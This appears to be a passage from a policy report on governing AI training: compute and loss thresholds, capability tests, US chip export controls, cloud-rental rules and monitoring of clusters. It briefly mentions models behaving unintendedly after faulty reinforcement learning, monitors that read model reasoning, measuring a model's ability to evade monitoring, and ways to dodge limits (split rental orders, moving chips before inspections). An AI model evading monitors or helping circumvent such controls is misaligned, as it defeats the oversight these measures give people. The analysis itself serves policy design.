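Two university projects show how the alternatives differ. One pretrains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as in the example with 4,000 H100s, and spends about $30 million in all. The other fine-tunes one of the best open-weight models.

| Rule | University pretraining project | University fine-tuning project | Large lab's strong model below 10^26 FLOP |
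|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 line | Not covered | Not covered | Missed |
| 10^25 line for everyone | Covered | Not covered | Covered if above 10^25 |
| 10^25 line for large developers | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if above 10^25 |
| Line at a tenth of the largest run | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if above about 5 × 10^25 |
| Capability test | Has to test; probably passes | Could be covered | Covered |
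| Developer's spending above $500 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Affected only if its method is exceptional | Unaffected | Limits the base model, not later training |

#### A lower or moving line

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP for every developer would put the pretraining project in the same category as the large labs. Kumar and Manning also studied a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If set at a tenth of that run's compute, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a number a regulator could plan for. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a model at that threshold would cost about $110 million at late-2026 prices, far beyond a university's budget.

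To set a threshold relative to the largest training run, regulators would have to know the size of that run, which labs often keep secret. The threshold would also rise with the largest lab's spending, so a more efficient developer could fall below it even as its models improved.

#### A test of capability

A capability test targets what lawmakers care about, and a dangerous model could not escape it by being trained efficiently. But the test comes late and is expensive. The pretraining project would have to pay for tests even if its model turned out weak, so Heim and Koessler prefer using compute to decide who must test.

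Results also depend on how the tester runs the test. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that agents appeared more capable when they could use more compute on each task. A model could therefore score below a legal limit in a university's test that uses little compute and above it in a government's test that uses more. A law would need to specify the compute allowed per task as well as the score.

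If a university fine-tuned Kimi K3.1 Pro, the resulting model would be nearly as capable as the original, or more capable in one domain, though the university would have contributed very little of that ability. A rule based only on the finished model would give the university the same duties as Moonshot. Lawmakers could avoid this by covering only new abilities that the fine-tuning added, or by exempting small modifications, as the EU does.

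#### A test of the developer

A law can instead use the developer's total resources as a criterion. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several ways to qualify as a large developer, including spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and development, raising more than $1 billion for AI, employing more than 500 people in AI work, and training a system with more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer must also control systems that meet a capability requirement.

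A university project that spends $30 million is well below the $500 million threshold, while Anthropic spent $500 million on research and development about every nine days in the first half of 2026. The spending test also includes experiments, which a count of one model's training compute leaves out. Experiments and other unreleased work used about 90% of OpenAI's development compute in 2024.

Spending tests can also miss developers of strong models, such as MiniMax and Z.ai. Each spent between $140 million and $220 million on development compute in a year, and would probably have stayed under the $500 million line. Fundraising tests can cover developers that have used relatively little compute. Mirendil has raised $1.2 billion, so it would meet that part of the initiative's test, although its first model took at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

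A stricter version would limit how much compute large companies use to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose how to define the compute this limit should cover. Because a company could relabel its work to get around the limit, they would rather count some harmless research than miss research that speeds up progress. They treat work that uses little compute as negligible, so a university's experiments would hardly matter even if the limit applied to universities.

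#### A limit on pretraining loss

When Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November 2026, he proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements (main passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to exceed a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure.

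Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would not weaken as training methods improved, because a developer that reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute would still reach the limit. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who similarly considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency accounts for so much recent progress.

Comparing developers' losses would require a common unit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.58, so if the limit were between those values, only the second would appear to have passed it. Measuring loss per byte on a shared set of texts, as Magic did, would solve this.

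The measurements would also have to be precise. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, OpenAI's models would cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks. At the rate before 2026, crossing it would have taken eleven months.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Kaplan welcomed the proposal but gave three objections. First, loss does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, and a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, developers could get around the limit at almost no cost by changing the training in a way that worsens the loss but not the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely than pretraining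 to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would add three measurements: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would deal with the first objection but bring back the difficulties of testing capability.

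Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the second objection with a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require inspecting the training code and data. They also worry that labs would keep discovering better methods without using them. If someone then stole the methods, or a lab abandoned the agreement, capabilities could jump. They still support a loss limit if a neutral third party enforces it, because it would gain time and other limits could follow.

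A legal limit based on loss would barely affect universities. Measuring the loss of a finished base model takes little compute, and Olmo 3 and Apertus are well behind the frontier. Fine-tuning an existing model would not count, because it does not improve the base model. The small developers most likely to reach the limit are those with unusually efficient methods. After a $4 million run that used less than a fifth of the compute allowed under the EU's threshold, Magic reported a lower loss than the open base models it tested.

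## Controlling chips when training gets cheaper

A compute threshold relies on developers to count their own FLOP honestly. Governments can also regulate chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. The United States restricts who may buy advanced AI chips and, since November 2026, who may rent them abroad. Some people propose an international agreement to monitor or cap every large cluster. All these measures get weaker as training becomes more efficient, because training a given model then takes fewer chips.

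### DeepSeek as a test of export controls

The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so DeepSeek's success in January 2025 raised the question of whether the controls had failed. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had become more important.

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model somewhat weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost about an eighth as much to train by late 2024. Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3's $5.6 million was close to the trend. Amodei expected companies to spend such savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips. AI smarter than almost all humans would then take millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers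 can hide a billion dollars of trade, but that hiding $10 billion or more is much harder. Controls could therefore keep China from getting millions of chips, even if they couldn't stop tens of thousands.

DeepSeek's reported chips fit this account fairly well. The quantities below, apart from the 2,048 H800s, are the estimates by SemiAnalysis given earlier.

| Chip | US rule on sales to China | What DeepSeek reportedly had |
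|---|---|---|
| A100 | Legal until October 2022 | 10,000, bought in 2021 |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | About 10,000, of which V3 used 2,048 |
| H100 | Banned since its release | About 10,000, if the estimate is right |
| H20 | Legal until April 2025, allowed again that July | Most of the remaining 30,000 |

Amodei thinks Nvidia probably shipped DeepSeek's H800s before the ban and that any H100s must have been smuggled. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s more than a year after their sale became illegal, so a ban can take years to have its full effect. V3 is therefore weak evidence that smuggling defeats the controls. H100s would be better evidence if someone could confirm that DeepSeek has them.

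Others argue that the chip shortage made Chinese developers more efficient and gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are adopting more compute-efficient open-weight models, and that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. DeepSeek's engineers also wrote communication software to cope with the H800's links, which were slow only because of the controls.

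Most of V3's savings are harder to attribute to chip scarcity. Mistral had used a mixture-of-experts design earlier, American labs already trained in 8 bits, and Magic reported a much larger gain without facing export controls. Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. The controls probably influenced which problems its engineers worked on, but developers with plenty of chips also have good reason to use them efficiently.

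Amodei's forecast about chips was half right. Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more H100s by the end of 2025, but most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. About 33,000 H100s can do that much computation in 100 days at 35% utilisation. Companies use millions of chips to run experiments, serve customers and train several models at once. Chip controls can therefore limit how much AI a country develops and uses without stopping it from training one strong model.

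### American policy since DeepSeek

The US has both tightened and loosened its controls since then. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and let Nvidia resume them three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security eased the rules for the more powerful H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the bureau reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

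Few H200s had reached China by the summer. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes the head of the bureau telling Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the same official had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

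Congress is moving the other way. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), this was the last approval they needed to join the bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The ban will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

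### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which projects 141,000 by early 2028. It has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

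With 7% of the largest data centre's computing power, Horinger could still perform 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation. Huawei's chips may run at lower utilisation, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Even at 17.5%, Horinger could perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed.

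A Chinese company may already have done a large training run on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Microsoft used 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a model of about that size. If each Chinese chip did only a tenth as much useful work as an H100, 50,000 of them could do the same run in about six weeks. The claim is therefore arithmetically plausible, but this estimate doesn't show that Meituan kept so many chips working together.

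China is much further behind in producing chips. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 11 times as much as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, and will get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the 2028 figures puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, that share would still be about 11%.

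American chip sales could add far more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so three million would match the computing power of 37 data centres the size of Horinger. US decisions on chip sales could therefore affect Chinese capacity more than Huawei's progress does over the next few years.

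Estimates of China's total computing capacity are less reliable than estimates for a single site, because Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme, in which cloud providers identify who uses their chips. Without one, the government can't tell how much computing Chinese companies use or what they use it for.

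### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a company that could not legally buy a chip could often rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

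The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes this route. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. These companies' foreign subsidiaries count too. Data centres must check who owns their customers, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network, are exempt.

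Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

- One H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- 12 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A Chinese company that rented 2,048 H800s, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would be well over the limit. But it could repeat V3's pretraining with 760 H100s in about 145 days at 35% utilisation. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the same number of chips could match V3 in less than a month by late 2027.

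The company could also split its order, getting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and combining them through pooled training. This might not trigger the threshold, which applies to one data centre or to several that work as a linked whole. The rule might treat the sites as linked once a training run connects them, but each provider would see only its own part of the run.

Chips can also be diverted after a legal sale. The rule now requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company that US policymakers are examining, and says that some of those chips may have gone to China. If a large share did, Amodei was too confident that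 trade on this scale is hard to hide, though the scrutiny of these deals is some evidence for his view.

### What monitoring would have to cover

An agreement to limit training would have to cover far more than the best-known labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

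| User | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | 10–15% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | – |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | – |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier lab together | – | About 15% |
| World total in operation | 12–16 million | 100% |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres and Epoch AI converted it into chips. The shares also depend on how long chips take to go into service after being sold, so the world total is a range.

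With a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents, about 12 million were outside the three companies, enough for about 360 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Most were used for other work, such as recommending content or running open-weight models, but an owner can switch many of the same chips to training. A monitor would therefore need to know what large clusters are used for as well as where they are.

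The top labs' share of the world's compute is likely to grow. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two largest users start with 20% of the total, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Inspectors would then have fewer important companies to visit, but the compute held by everyone else would still grow nearly fiftyfold. Epoch AI doubts that growth at this pace can last without a dramatic change in the economy.

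Satellites can help find the largest sites. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, which has 170 megawatts of computing load, relies partly on images of the site's cooling equipment. The 4,000 H100s in the earlier example draw about 3.6 megawatts, so they are much easier to hide among ordinary industrial buildings.

For smaller sites, a monitor would need records of chip sales, or chips that can report their location. The Chip Security Act, another of the measures planned for the defence bill, would require exported chips to have a security mechanism within a year of the Act becoming law. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would choose between a location check and a "periodic" inspection. Rehman rightly objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit, but inspections at short notice would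 be a simple remedy. Even a reliable location check would not reveal who was using a chip or for what, so cloud providers would also have to check their customers.

### How long a cap would last

Suppose an agreement aims to keep a dangerous capability out of reach of unmonitored clusters, and training a model with that capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today. If methods improve threefold, it takes 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 4,000 H100s is still too small, since it can perform only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The earlier formula for a follower's delay also gives the time until the cluster is large enough. Training the model today takes 25 times as much compute as the cluster can perform in 100 days, so if efficiency grows sixfold a year, the time is ln(25) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.8 years, or about 22 months.

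| Compute needed today | Cluster | Efficiency grows 6-fold a year | 4-fold a year | 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 H100s | 22 months | 28 months | 56 months |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 B200s | 16 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 H100s | 14 months | 18 months | 37 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 B200s | 9 months | 11 months | 23 months |

These are the times until the 100-day run could start, if the cluster's owner gets every improvement immediately.

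The agreement could lower its cap each year to compensate. To keep a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today out of reach of any 100-day run, it would have to limit unmonitored clusters to about 33,000 H100s now. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, the limit would be 5,600 after one year, 930 after two and 155 after three. Stanford's Marlowe cluster, with 248 H100s, would by then need monitoring.

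Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute started an argument in December about how cheaper training affects chip controls. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If strong models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another participant added that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

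Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, and the methods developed since are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov also expects Anthropic's next larger model to need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would occupy half a million H100s for 100 days, and a cluster of that size would be hard to hide.

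If Nesov's guesses are correct, the reply is right about the present. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs roughly 30 megawatts, so a secret project would still have to hide a large site. But if efficiency grows sixfold a year, 3.6 megawatts would be enough about 14 months later. Compute verification can therefore monitor the next generation of models for longer than it can stop the current generation from spreading.

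An agreement could last longer if it also slowed research. In Tadepalli's formula, given earlier, progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.45. If the agreement cut research compute to a tenth, progress would slow to about 35% of its previous pace, and the 22 months in the table would become about five years. The exponent is a guess. Experiments are also harder to monitor than final runs because researchers can split them into small jobs. Still, if an agreement limits only final runs, labs can keep looking for ways to do the next run with less compute.

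A cap on training can't stop someone from using a model that already exists. A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, and anyone can download an open-weight model. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have controlled exports of some model weights, but the government never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including that control.

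### What tighter rules would cost small groups

The November rule adds little work for a university in, say, Germany or Canada that rents a few hundred GPUs, though the university may have to show its cloud provider who owns it. A Chinese start-up, or one elsewhere with a Chinese parent company, may be unable to rent more than about 760 H100s unless its provider gets a licence.

A Brazilian university would have to pay $199 million, including import duty, for 4,000 H100s, and its supplier would now also need a licence. Companies based in the US, or with a US parent, are exempt if suppliers report the shipments. An American cloud company could therefore build a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian university could, and the university might end up renting from it. Renting conflicts with the aim of countries that want to train models on their own hardware.

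The 2025 framework had an exception for small buyers. Its limit was 26.9 million units of processing performance per year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. That is nearly three times as many chips as the largest American university cluster described earlier has. The summary of the November rule mentions no similar exception for the five additional countries, and restoring one would spare universities there most of the paperwork.

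An exception of this size would be much riskier in an agreement that caps training. In 100 days, 1,700 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, in about 20 months that would be enough to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Regulators could instead exempt small clusters from licensing but still require operators to keep records of large jobs. This would add little work for most universities, because the software that shares a cluster among hundreds of users already logs who runs what, and a job that fills the whole machine for three months would be easy to spot. A start-up with its own cluster would have to let someone outside the company check its logs.
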